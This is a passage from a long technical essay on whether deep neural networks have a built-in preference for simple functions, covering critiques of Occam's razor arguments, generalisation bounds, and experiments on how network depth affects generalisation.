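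They compared the predictions with 1,000 training runs for each of three targets, using training sets of different sizes. The networks were trained with a variant of gradient descent that concentrates on examples the network gets wrong. The predictions matched the main trends for both values of σ. Since the calculation uses the full target function, it explains the results but cannot forecast the error on a task whose answer is unknown.

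An experiment by Mingard and his colleagues addresses whether a learner needs a restriction as well as a preference. They discarded every function above a chosen complexity and varied this cap. A cap below the target's complexity usually prevented the learner from fitting the training data. Raising the cap above the target's complexity made a learner with no preference steadily worse, as the finite-class theorem suggests, but it hardly affected the network with σ = 1, which rarely chose very complex functions even when they were available. This suggests that a restriction adds little when the preference is already strong and the target is simple. The result is only indirect evidence about depth limits, because the cap limited the complexity of the truth table rather than the number of layers.

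### Functions outside the bias

On very complex targets, the networks did poorly at both values of σ. Some failure is unavoidable, because no learner can beat chance on some targets without doing worse than chance on others.

Parity is one of those others. In the appendices to *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a 2023 preprint of the same work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues report that networks trained on parity can do worse than chance on unseen inputs. They also discuss a function of five bits that outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal. This rule takes a few words to describe and needs only an XOR gate and a NOT gate, but it never appeared in 100 million random draws.

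The prior therefore differs from a preference for few gates or short programs, since parity is simple by both of those measures. It overlaps with those preferences because most functions that need long descriptions are rare under the prior, but so are some functions with short descriptions. Whether such a preference counts as a form of Occam's razor is a separate dispute.

### The referees' objections

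In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper by Mingard and his colleagues, one anonymous referee objected that "the authors picked the wrong title", since the main evidence came from ten-layer networks on seven Boolean inputs, a setting nobody uses in practice. The referee also found the results on image data too preliminary to support a general claim.

Mingard and his colleagues compared their small networks to the Ising model, which leaves out most details of real magnets but still explains important features of magnetism. They pointed out that 2^64 possible fits leave plenty of room for overfitting, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave similar results. They added a test with 128 Boolean inputs, in which an ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with slightly larger σ did not generalise at all.

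One referee was not persuaded, but the other two recommended publication. The title changed from a question to a statement before the paper was published.

The 128-input test answers much of the complaint about size, because it makes it unlikely that the effect depends on having only seven inputs. The comparison between values of σ is good evidence that the prior affects generalisation. But a test on Boolean functions cannot show that the data people care about are simple in the same sense. For image data, the researchers could measure complexity only roughly, and could not calculate the full prediction that worked for seven inputs.

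Mingard and his colleagues ask why high-capacity networks generalise at all, and leave aside how to choose among networks that already generalise reasonably well. Choosing between 20 and 100 layers would fall under the second question, as do other changes to the architecture. They also expect training to add useful biases of its own, especially in large language models, so the random-weight prior alone is not enough to choose a depth.

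### What more layers do to the prior

The effect of extra layers depends on the type of unit and the size of the weights. For the seven-input ReLU networks, Valle Pérez and his colleagues compared a single unit with networks of one, two, five and eight hidden layers, using a million random draws for each. Complex functions became more common up to two hidden layers, probably because the smallest networks could not represent many of them. Beyond two, the networks could represent about the same range of functions, and simpler ones became more common.

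Mingard and his colleagues also cite their earlier proof that in infinitely wide ReLU networks, each added layer strengthens the bias towards functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s. This bias can become too strong, as in Fink's circuits. Fink cites a result by Alexander Mozeika and colleagues that infinitely deep random ReLU networks compute only constant Boolean functions.

In the abstract of the May 2018 version of their paper, Valle Pérez and his colleagues made the broader claim that deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a stronger simplicity bias than shallow ones. The supporting experiment used random weights, so it did not show what happens in trained networks. Later versions omit the claim from their abstracts, though an appendix still includes the comparison of deep and shallow networks on seven Boolean inputs.

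In tanh networks, the weights determine whether small differences between inputs grow or shrink from layer to layer, and depth compounds the effect. Suppose each layer multiplies a small difference between two inputs by 1.1. After 100 layers, the difference would be nearly 14,000 times as large if nothing stopped its growth. With a factor of 0.9, it would shrink to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size. A very deep ordered network, in which differences shrink, therefore gives almost the same output for every input.

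In the chaotic regime, depth removes the simplicity bias. Mingard and his colleagues proved in the appendices to their 2023 paper that the prior of infinitely wide tanh networks becomes uniform as depth and σ grow without limit. The outputs for different inputs become independent fair coin tosses, so every labelling of m inputs has probability 2^(−m). A learner with this prior does no better on unseen inputs than a lookup table.

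Practical networks have limited depth, so the transition between regimes is gradual. In their reply to the referees, Mingard and colleagues explain that infinitely deep tanh networks are at the edge of chaos only when σ = 1. At ten layers, the balance between simple and complex functions only starts to shift noticeably at about σ = 1.5. They expect the shift to start closer to 1 with more layers, which would leave less room for error in setting the weights of deeper tanh networks.

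They also saw the damage in trained networks. They trained tanh networks with two to ten hidden layers until the networks fitted every image in a training set of 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Error on new images rose with σ. It also rose with the number of layers, because extra layers moved the networks further into the chaotic regime. Extra depth made overfitting worse in these experiments, but the researchers had chosen unusual settings to weaken the bias, and a designer could fix the problem by starting with smaller weights.

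For ReLU networks, these results give little reason to limit depth and some reason to expect that a very tight limit would weaken the preference for simple functions. The evidence comes mostly from random weights, small Boolean problems and infinitely wide networks, so it does not show that a 100-layer network predicts better than a 20-layer one. A stronger preference for simple functions can also be a disadvantage, because a network that has it will need more examples to learn a complicated rule.

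## The case against calling these preferences Occam's razor

Deep networks may well prefer simple functions, and this preference may help them predict. Some critics accept both points but deny that Occam's razor explains the networks' success, because the theorems that support the razor concern a different kind of simplicity.

Sterkenburg and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. The classical theorems connect a small generalisation gap with the low capacity of a model class. The newer accounts concern which function training produces when many fit the data perfectly. Researchers find that it tends to be one with small weights, a smooth curve or a short description. They call such functions simple and conclude that this tendency leads to good predictions.

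Sterkenburg and colleagues object to that conclusion. They know of no theorem that links an individual function's simplicity to good predictions in the way that the classical theorems do for classes of functions. They suspect that the conclusion seems safe only because the word "simplicity" reminds people of a principle that did have a proof. The conclusion may still be true, but it is a substantial assumption that needs its own support.

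### Small classes of complicated functions

In 1978, nine years before the theorem named after Occam, Judea Pearl considered classes containing every hypothesis below some complexity limit and found that lowering the limit improves the guarantee. But as Sterkenburg notes, Pearl added that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", because any other class with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

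Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, gives an extreme example. Suppose someone writes every possible classification rule as a program and numbers the programs in alphabetical order. With n training examples, the learner may use only the rules numbered p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than n. For 1,000 examples, that leaves 168 rules. The number for p = 5 already has more than 2,000 digits, so nearly all these programs are enormously long. A rule that errs on 2% of cases has less than a two-in-a-billion chance of fitting 1,000 random examples. There is therefore less than a one-in-three-million chance that any of the 168 rules has an error of 2% or more and still fits every example. If one of these programs fits all the examples, it has the same guarantee as a rule that does so from a list of 168 short ones.

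The example has a weakness, because "rule number 5^(5^5)" is itself a short description. Whenever a small class has a short definition, anyone can describe a member briefly by giving its position in the class. But the guarantee would be just as strong if somebody picked 168 long programs by tossing coins and wrote down the list before seeing the data.

Simple hypotheses usually form small classes, since few short descriptions exist. Straight lines are simpler than quadratic curves by most people's standards, and also form a class of lower capacity. Sterkenburg accepts that this link may help explain why preferring simple hypotheses so often works. The link does not justify the preference, because the theorems apply equally to small classes of complicated hypotheses.

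Intuitions about simplicity can also be a poor guide to capacity. Vapnik's sine curves label an input x by whether sin(αx) is positive or negative, and α is the only adjustable number. For the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, setting α to 1,011π gives negative, positive and negative. Multiplying by each input moves a different digit of 1,011 into the units place, where an odd digit makes the sine negative and an even one makes it positive. Choosing the digits can therefore produce any labels for any number of such inputs, so the VC dimension is infinite. Vapnik understood Occam's razor as advice to use few parameters, and concluded that statisticians should perhaps discard it. Sterkenburg prefers to call the sine curves a complex class, because they can fit so many patterns.

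### Simple in which language?

How simple a hypothesis looks depends on the language that describes it. The best-known illustration is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 puzzle. In Aaronson's version, something is "grue" if it is green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before that date and green afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The first seems simpler to an English speaker. But people whose language had only "grue" and "bleen" would have to describe a green emerald as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards.

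The same thing can happen with circuits. Suppose one laboratory stores each example as 20 ordinary bits, while another stores running parities, so that its kth bit is the parity of the first k original bits. Both laboratories have the same information. In the first, copying the last original bit takes no gates, and computing the parity of all 20 takes 19 XOR gates in at least five levels. In the second, the parity of all 20 is the last stored bit, so copying it takes no gates, while recovering the last original bit takes one XOR gate. A preference for few gates or few levels would lead the two laboratories to different functions.

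Capacity does not change in this way. If each laboratory allows all circuits of up to 20 gates, the two classes contain different functions, but they have the same size and the same VC dimension. The classical theorems therefore give both laboratories the same guarantee, although one class may contain a much better function for the task.

Aaronson thinks the choice of language matters less than Goodman's puzzle suggests. If two languages differ only in vocabulary, translating between them usually lengthens a description by at most a constant factor. Someone who has only the word "grue" can define "green" once and use it from then on. Replacing each XOR gate in a circuit with four NAND gates multiplies the number of gates by four, however long the input is. Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect" that matters less as learning problems grow.

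Languages that differ in what they can express concisely are an exception, and Aaronson's example is a limit on depth. If one language allows expressions nested only two deep and another allows any depth, some descriptions can be exponentially longer in the first. Two-level circuits of AND and OR gates are such a language, so they need half a million gates to compute 20-bit parity. A tight depth limit can therefore change which functions look simple far more than swapping one small gate for another. This supports counting gates rather than levels, although the size of the effect depends on the type of gate. Threshold circuits can compute parity in two levels with few gates.

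The argument describes what happens as problems grow, but a learner faces one problem of a fixed size. For any particular function, a designer can invent a language that gives it a one-letter name. Aaronson accepts that complexity theory does not solve the puzzle, and he thinks that why green suits the world better than grue is mostly a question about the world.

### The dispute over the 1987 theorem

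Aaronson views the theorem itself fairly favourably. The members of a small class all have short descriptions in some language. He writes that, to the extent that Occam's razor recommends short descriptions, the theorem "comes closer than one might have thought possible" to justifying it mathematically.

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, rejects this reading. Blumer and his colleagues proved in 1987 that a learner succeeds if it efficiently finds a sufficiently short hypothesis that fits the data. Herrmann proved a parallel theorem for a learner that considers equally many hypotheses but takes the most complex ones available, and it needs the same number of examples. If the 1987 theorem justifies preferring simple hypotheses, the parallel theorem would justify preferring complex ones. Herrmann concludes that learning works when the class is small and contains a hypothesis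 that is approximately correct. This requires some similarity among the hypotheses. He thinks learning depends mostly on this assumption, which the usual presentations leave unstated.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the parallel is faulty. A learner cannot always pick the most complex hypotheses, because it may be possible to write the same function in ever longer ways. They also argue that the 1987 theorem needs no assumption of similarity. If the true rule has a description of ℓ bits and there are m examples, the learner may return any description of up to

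ℓ^c · m^α

bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1. This limit is never below ℓ, so the permitted hypotheses always include the true rule. A class of complicated hypotheses offers no such assurance unless the designer already knows something about the rule.

The limit is also generous. If the true rule takes 100 bits and the learner sees a million examples, with c = 1 and α = ½, it may return a description of 100,000 bits. The finite-class bound then requires about 693,000 examples for an error of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, so a million are enough. The theorem therefore covers a learner whose answer is a thousand times longer than necessary, so it does not amount to advice to choose the simplest explanation.

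The reply is right that short descriptions have a real advantage, because a learner can start with the shortest and raise the limit until the class includes the target, without knowing anything about the target in advance. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that other orderings with a natural starting point would also work in principle. Shalizi, who sympathises with much of the reply, still considers Herrmann's learners well defined. These learners depend on the choice of representation, but so do the learners in the 1987 theorem.

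Both sides, including Keinath-Esmail and Louis, agree that the theorem makes short descriptions a practical way to organise a search but does not make simple hypotheses more likely to be true. Keinath-Esmail and Louis hold this view even though Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, showing that a learner of the 1987 kind exists for many efficiently learnable classes. This does not show that such a learner does better than others. Louis's agreement is notable because he also co-wrote Valle Pérez's and Mingard's studies of random networks, which describe the networks' simplicity bias as a built-in Occam's razor.

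### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to rule out any general argument for simplicity. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the day's bowl will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible histories and 128 methods of prediction. Each method gets every prediction right in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and gets every prediction wrong in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, "the same as yesterday" and "the opposite of yesterday" are therefore both wrong half the time.

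The average counts all histories as equally likely, which makes each bowl an independent toss of a fair coin, so earlier bowls contain no information about later ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. If three tasty bowls in a row and three bad ones in a row were each even slightly more likely than the other histories, "the same as yesterday" would do better than "the opposite of yesterday".

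The theorems show that no method using only the data can succeed in every possible situation. Each method needs a bias, and logic alone cannot establish that a bias towards simple functions is the right one. The theorems do not show that all biases work equally well in the actual world, or that a bias towards simplicity is useless.

They also do not invalidate the classical guarantees. A rule such as "return the function in this class with the fewest training errors" takes two inputs, the data and a class that the user supplies. Given enough data, the rule will probably find a function nearly as good as the best one in any low-capacity class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative justification. It explains why minimising training errors is more sensible than maximising them, but it does not guarantee that the class contains a good function.

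Sterkenburg extends this reasoning to structural risk minimisation, where the learner trades fit for lower capacity. Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues had found that such a learner has a better guarantee than plain error minimisation if the truth lies in the simpler class, and a worse one if it lies in the more complex class. Sterkenburg answers that anyone who wants to search a very large class and still have a guarantee needs to penalise capacity, whether or not the truth is simple. This advice is about how to get a guarantee, whereas the claim that simple functions predict better than other perfect fits is about which functions are close to the truth.

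### A guarantee for a single function

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives perhaps the best reply to the critics. Wilson argues that decades-old theorems already explain why flexible models with a preference for simplicity generalise. One of them applies to individual functions. Before seeing the data, the designer gives every function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's error on new data is at most its training error plus

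√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Like McAllester's theorem, the bound does not depend on the capacity of the class. If the weight roughly halves with each extra bit of description, a function with a short description gets a strong guarantee even when the class can fit any data. To use the bound, an engineer can train a network, compress it and measure the file size. According to Wilson, researchers have obtained informative bounds of this kind for models with billions of parameters.

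Suppose a network trained on 50,000 images compresses to 5,000 bits. With 99% confidence, its error on new images is at most about 19 percentage points above its training error. If the training labels are instead chosen at random from ten categories, any function that reproduces them needs a description of about 166,000 bits, because random labels contain that much information. The bound then exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee. Unlike a bound on the capacity of the class, this bound distinguishes training on true labels from training on random labels, the two cases in the experiment by Zhang and his colleagues.

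Sterkenburg and colleagues consider two kinds of theorem that might seem to fill the gap. The first kind, norm-based bounds, uses the size of a trained network's weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these bounds use that size only to define a class, the networks with weights up to that size, and then bound the error across the whole class. Norm-based bounds are also usually too loose to be informative for networks that fit their data perfectly. Compression bounds, like the one Wilson uses, apply to a single function and can be informative. But they are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have high prior weight, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

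The theorem also allows any weights, as Wilson acknowledges. A designer could give Shalizi's 168 enormous programs the highest weights, and they would then get the strongest guarantees. Sterkenburg quotes a standard textbook's comment on this kind of bound, that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". Since the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 2^k functions can have a weight of 2^(−k) or higher. A function with a high weight therefore belongs to a small class that the designer fixed in advance, and Pearl's remark applies here too.

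Still, the reply answers more of the objection than the critics suggest. Once a network has fitted the data and compressed well, an engineer can apply the bound without assuming that the world is simple, because the training error and the file size can both be measured. The assumption is needed to explain why a function with a short description fitted the data. The classical theorems leave a similar question open, since a small class may contain no function that fits the data.

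The bound is less helpful with noisy labels, where perfect fits are most puzzling. Suppose one label in ten is replaced by a random wrong category. A function that fits all 50,000 labels must also encode the errors, which takes about 39,000 bits, so the bound cannot fall below 52%. A network might do far better in practice, and the theorem would not explain why. A learner that ignored the wrong labels could have a much shorter description and a better guarantee, but it would be trading fit for simplicity, as the classical advice recommends.

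### Why simple functions might predict well

If a preference for simple functions needs an assumption, it matters what supports that assumption. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible sources of support without endorsing any.

The broadest answer is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen has proposed a basic principle for reasoning about physics, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a general claim is hard to believe without evidence. The success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but that success is what they want to explain. This objection is not decisive, since scientists often accept a hypothesis because it explains what they observe. A bigger problem is that "simple" could mean many things. Parity has a small circuit and a short program, yet the networks that Mingard and his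 colleagues trained on it could do worse than chance.

Another possibility is that people make the data simple. Researchers decide what to measure, which categories to use and which examples to keep, and these choices may leave patterns that a learner can find, even if nobody puts them in by hand. An image network, for example, receives only the colour values of the pixels. This explanation is plausible for curated collections of images in ten familiar categories. It is weaker for language models because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, developers gather text from the internet and do little to construct the data beyond identifying it as language.

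The most cautious answer is that the preference suits some kinds of data and not others. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have distinctive statistical regularities, including correlations that follow a power law across scales, and that deep networks are good at exploiting them. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of standard ReLU networks was close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Such claims are the easiest to support because researchers can test them one domain at a time. But Sterkenburg and colleagues see this answer as a retreat, because it gives up on a general principle comparable to the classical one.

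The defenders accept at least part of this argument. After describing the networks' bias towards simple functions, Keinath-Esmail and Louis write that the key question for AI is "why is the data that we care about so simple?" They consider this a question about the world rather than about whether a rule of reasoning is justified.

### What this means for depth

A limit on both depth and size restricts the model class, so a classical guarantee can apply. For example, the finite-class bound gives such a guarantee for circuits of up to 20 two-input gates. Adding a limit of five levels can only shrink the class, so the guarantee still holds. But it would also hold if the designer instead required at least 15 levels, since that class is also a subset of the 20-gate circuits. Both restricted classes even contain a circuit for 20-bit parity. The bound gets tighter as the designer rules out more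 circuits, whether they are deep or shallow.

A designer who prefers the shallow class needs a reason to think it is more likely to contain a good function. Knowledge of the task might provide one. A few layers may be enough if the labels come from people who glance at a picture for a fraction of a second. But when each label is the result of a long calculation in which every step uses the previous result, a tight depth limit may leave only poor approximations. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos observed in 1999 that the theorems don't show which small class to choose.

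The claim that deep networks already prefer simple functions needs support beyond experiments on networks. Those experiments can show which functions networks tend to compute, but not whether the functions behind photographs, text or medical records are simple in the same sense. This may even depend on how people record the data. A laboratory that stores running parities could train a network to compute parity by copying a single input, while the same architecture might fail completely on the original bits.

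Wilson's practical lesson holds whatever the preference is called. He compared polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a degree-15 polynomial that had a larger penalty on its higher-degree terms. On three problems of varying complexity, the penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better with every amount of data. By analogy, a designer who is unsure how much depth a task needs could penalise the use of extra layers instead of removing them. If the task turns out to need many steps, enough data could overcome the penalty. The polynomials illustrate the idea but do not show that a penalty on depth would work as well in a neural network.

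## Does added depth hurt once the training data are fitted?

One way to test whether added depth hurts is to train networks of different depths until each fits every training example, then compare their error on new data. Supporters of a depth limit expect this error to rise with depth, because extra layers would mostly help the network fit accidents in the data. People who think deep networks already favour simple functions expect it to stay level or fall, because extra layers would strengthen that preference. If the shallower networks didn't fit the training data, extra layers could improve predictions just by lowering the training error.

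In most small image experiments of this kind, extra layers made predictions worse or made no difference, while extra width improved them. Depth often helps language models, but these models rarely fit their training data fully.

### Residual networks with up to 100 layers

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, trained residual networks with 10 to 100 layers, at three widths, on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10. All of the networks reached almost zero error on the training images. As depth increased, the test loss (the average squared error on new images) first fell and then rose. The test loss kept falling as width increased.

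The width was held fixed, so deeper networks also had more weights. With standard layer sizes, the widest networks would have about 5 million weights at 10 layers and 60 million at 100. But the number of weights cannot fully explain why deeper networks did worse, because doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, and wider networks did better.

Nichani and colleagues attribute the rise in test loss to the capacity of deep networks, since even the deepest fitted the training data easily. But gradient descent could still find solutions in deeper networks that fit the data and generalize worse. Two further tests give the capacity explanation mixed support. Enlarging the convolutional filters also raised the test loss without adding layers. However, adding layers to the third of the network's four stages did more harm than adding them to the first, and beyond 30 layers the main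 experiment added them only to the third.

The pattern also appeared with 5,000 training images. In the narrowest networks, which still had some training error even when very deep, the test loss levelled off instead of rising. This may explain why other researchers found that deeper image networks did better, since Nichani and colleagues point out that those networks had not reached near-zero training loss.

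*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its residual networks also fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly once they were large enough, but their predictions kept improving as they grew deeper. The two experiments may have differed in the range of depths, the number of images or the training method. Whatever the reason, deep networks that fit their data don't always produce a U-shaped curve.

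### A cause other than capacity

Nichani and colleagues also removed width from the comparison by studying infinitely wide convolutional networks. When gradient descent trains such a network in small enough steps, an exact formula gives the trained network's predictions. The formula predicts a new image's label from its similarity to each training image, as measured by a function called a kernel. The kernel depends on the number of layers, but the trained network fits the training data perfectly at every depth. With 250 pictures of planes and 250 of trucks, the test error again fell and then rose as the depth increased.

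To find out why, they analysed a simpler version without ReLUs, whose units pass on their sums unchanged. Its kernel multiplies each pixel of one image by each pixel of the other, weights each product according to the two pixels' positions, and adds up the results. In a network that averages over the whole image at the end, the weights start out equal, so the kernel compares only the total brightness of the two images. With more layers, pairs of positions that are far apart lose weight. At infinite depth, the kernel compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image. At some intermediate depths, it compares small neighbourhoods, so two images still count as similar if an object has moved slightly.

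The change is gradual. For a row of 28 pixels, the formulas imply that pairs of pixels ten positions apart eventually lose about 0.5% of their relative weight per layer. At that rate, they lose about 40% over 100 layers and more than 99% over 1,000.

The change comes from how the network treats the edges of the image. Nichani and colleagues assumed that it surrounds the image with zeros, as most convolutional networks do. If the image wraps around instead, so that the left edge meets the right, the simplified kernel does not change with depth.

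A network without ReLUs can compute only weighted sums of pixels, however many layers it has. In this model, therefore, extra depth does harm mainly by changing which perfect fit the network learns, and the best depth is the one at which that fit suits the images. The researchers checked this on 100 handwritten zeros and ones, training on ten at a time. The test loss was lowest at about the depth where the kernel best matched the function that generated the labels.

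The analysis shows that a U-shaped curve can appear even if the complexity of the available functions does not grow, though it does not show that this happens in ordinary residual networks. Where such a curve appears, a depth limit could still help, but the right limit would depend on the data.

### Networks found by guessing

Error could rise with depth because gradient descent picks worse functions in deeper networks, or because most of the functions that fit the training data are worse there. Peleg and Hein (2024) tried to separate these causes in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They drew network weights at random until they had found 100 networks that classified every training image correctly, then compared these with networks that gradient descent had trained on the same images.

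Guessing is slow because, with two classes, a random function fits 32 images only about once in four billion draws. The main experiments therefore used at most 32 images, from pairs of classes such as the digits 0 and 7 or birds and ships.

When the researchers widened a small convolutional network for digits from 269 weights to 43,746, the trained networks improved, while the random ones stayed about as accurate and just as likely to fit the data. Networks that generalise well appear to be rare among those that fit. With 16 images of zeros and sevens, random networks that fitted the images averaged about 83% accuracy on new images. Training those networks further with gradient descent raised the average to 95%.

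To test the effect of depth, Peleg and Hein started with a five-layer network and repeatedly removed the largest remaining layer, until two layers and 198 of the original 4,753 weights were left. Deeper random networks always did worse than shallower ones. Deeper trained networks did about the same as shallower ones on the easy task of telling zeros from sevens, where gradient descent could make up for the extra layers, but they did worse on harder pairs. Since random and trained networks followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein concluded that the harm came from the architecture.

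They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and they note that deeper networks often generalise well with enough data. They suspect the same is true of random networks, but testing this by guessing networks would take too long. Their comparison also changed depth and size together, so it cannot show which of the two caused the harm. The conclusions about width and depth rest on plain test accuracy, so they are not affected by the dispute with an earlier group over initialisation and normalised loss.

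### Two readings of a failed guess

Peleg and Hein found that deeper random networks were less likely to fit the training images. They took this as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions.

A drift towards constant functions would have the same effect. Deep random ReLU networks tend to give mostly one answer, much like the random circuits that Fink analysed. The training sets contained equal numbers of both classes, so a network that always gave the same answer could not fit them. Suppose a random function labels each image "7" independently with probability one half. It fits eight zeros and eight sevens about once in 65,000 draws. If the probability is 10%, it fits them about 3,500 times less often, even though such lopsided functions are simpler by most measures.

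This second reading is an inference, though Peleg and Hein do mention that random networks can lean towards constant predictions. One could test it directly by recording how often random networks of each depth give the same answer to nearly every image. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support. They tried a similar guessing experiment on a different task and had to abandon ReLUs because these turned so many values into zeros that guessing almost never produced a fit.

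If deeper networks tend towards constant functions, that would explain the failed guesses more easily than it would explain the errors of the networks that did fit. Those networks classified every training image correctly, yet the deeper ones still did worse on new images.

### More images and an extra layer

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied random networks with up to 600 training images in ten classes. Guessing weights at random would never fit that many images, so they used a method from physics that moves randomly through possible weight settings and avoids levels of accuracy it has already visited often. From its path, they estimated how many settings fit all the training images and how accurate those settings typically are on new ones. To make this feasible, they restricted each weight to 1 or −1.

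The deeper network had one more convolutional layer than the base network but only 0.4% more weights (76,282 against 75,958). Comparing the two isolates the effect of depth much better than removing most of a network's weights does. The table gives percentage accuracy on new images, both for handwritten digits and for small pictures of clothing.

| Training images | Random, base | Random, one more layer | Trained, base | Trained, one more layer |
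|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 digits | 28.5 | 29.5 | 58.7 | 55.2 |
| 300 digits | 66.6 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 78.8 |
| 600 digits | 75.0 | 72.9 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| 30 clothing | 31.7 | 32.4 | 58.8 | 53.6 |
| 300 clothing | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.5 | 72.8 |
| 600 clothing | 67.3 | 65.6 | 76.4 | 71.0 |

The extra layer helped the random networks in three cases and hurt them in three, but it lowered the trained networks' average accuracy in all six. The same was true when Pakman and colleagues trained on small batches of images instead of the whole set at once. Doubling the number of weights by adding width raised the trained networks' average accuracy every time.

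In this experiment, the harm seems to come more from training than from the architecture, contrary to Peleg and Hein's conclusion. The extra layer may have made training less reliable. With 300 digits, the spread between training runs rose from 0.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Several differences in the table are smaller than the spread, and networks with two-valued weights may not behave like ordinary ones.

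### What theory predicts for random networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a guarantee for ReLU networks whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit the data. Suppose the network has width W and depth D, but a smaller one, of width w and depth d, would be enough to explain the data. With n training examples, the error is at most about

w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For a network 100 units wide and ten layers deep, when one ten units wide and three layers deep would do, the top of the fraction is 30,000. A bound based on the capacity of the whole class would have roughly W²D², or a million, in its place.

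As in Vaintrob and Hänni's argument, imitations of a small network leave many weights free, so they make up a fairly large share of the settings that fit. A layer of the large network has W² weights, but only about wW of them need to be close to particular values, because the others connect to units that stay switched off. The bound grows with depth because each extra layer still has to pass the small network's values along, which restricts another wW weights.

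The bound also grows with width, at the same rate, so it does not explain why depth and width had such different effects in the experiments. It is only an upper limit, so the error itself may not rise. It does show that a network much deeper than necessary can still generalise without help from gradient descent, if it has enough examples.

Alexander and colleagues proved that depth can improve random networks. Their task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The network is a product of matrices, one for each layer, with no ReLUs. The true table has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row, so a five-by-five table has only nine free numbers instead of 25. As the depth D grows, the probability that a random network fits the measurements but predicts the rest of the table badly falls at least as fast as 1/D.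 Extra width has the opposite effect and eventually makes random networks no better than chance.

Depth helps here because a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, and the theorem assumes that the true table has rank one, the simplest possible case. A shallower network might do better on a table of higher rank. In experiments with five-by-five tables and 15 measurements, random networks improved with depth up to ten layers, while networks trained by gradient descent did well at every depth.

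### Distinct layers and repeated layers

Looped networks, like the transformers that Musat studied, can have far fewer distinct layers than steps. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a looped network that solves puzzles. It keeps a proposed answer and a working memory. A small network updates the memory six times and then the answer once, and it runs this cycle three times. With two layers, that makes 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 layers of computation. The model runs the whole process up to 16 times, starting each round from the previous answer, for a total of up to 672 layers.

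Jolicoeur-Martineau trained versions of the model on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles and tested them on 423,000 others. Each training puzzle also appeared in 1,000 shuffled forms that followed the rules of Sudoku.

| Version | Weights | Layers of computation per round | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| Four layers | 10 million | 48 | 79.5% |
| Two separate networks of two layers each | 10 million | 42 | 82.4% |
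| Two layers, fewer repetitions | 5 million | 12 | 73.7% |
| Two layers, more repetitions | 5 million | 72 | 84.2% |

Going from four layers to two raised accuracy by almost eight percentage points, and Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfitted. But the number of computing steps hardly changed, and both versions are very deep circuits by the usual definition of depth. The two-layer version has fewer distinct parts, so its description is shorter.

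The other versions support this interpretation. Using separate networks for the memory and the answer doubled the number of weights without adding any steps, and accuracy fell by five points. Cutting the steps from 42 to 12 with the weights unchanged lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. For this task, limiting the number of weights would have helped, but a tight limit on depth would have greatly reduced accuracy. Adding steps did not always help, though, since accuracy was lower at 72 steps than at 42.

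The comparison between two and four layers does not fully isolate the effect of adding layers. To keep the number of steps similar, the four-layer network ran 12 times per round, compared with 21 for the two-layer network, so it also had fewer chances to revise its memory. Jolicoeur-Martineau offers no theory of why repetition works so much better than a larger network.

### Cases where depth helps

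Results for language models differ, but these models rarely fit all their training data. Developers typically train them on far more text than they could memorise and go over most of it only once or a few times. If a deeper model predicts better, it may therefore just have learned more from the training text.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two language models with the same amount of computation and 1.01 billion weights each, not counting the vocabulary. The 36-layer model consistently did better than the wider nine-layer one. The developers did not establish where the benefit of depth ends. In Fahim and Karim's comparison, the 64-layer model, with a width of 2,896, did worse than a 32-layer model with a width of 4,096. Both had about 6.4 billion weights outside the vocabulary, so size does not explain the gap. The two results are compatible if nine layers are too few and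 64 are too many for models of these sizes.

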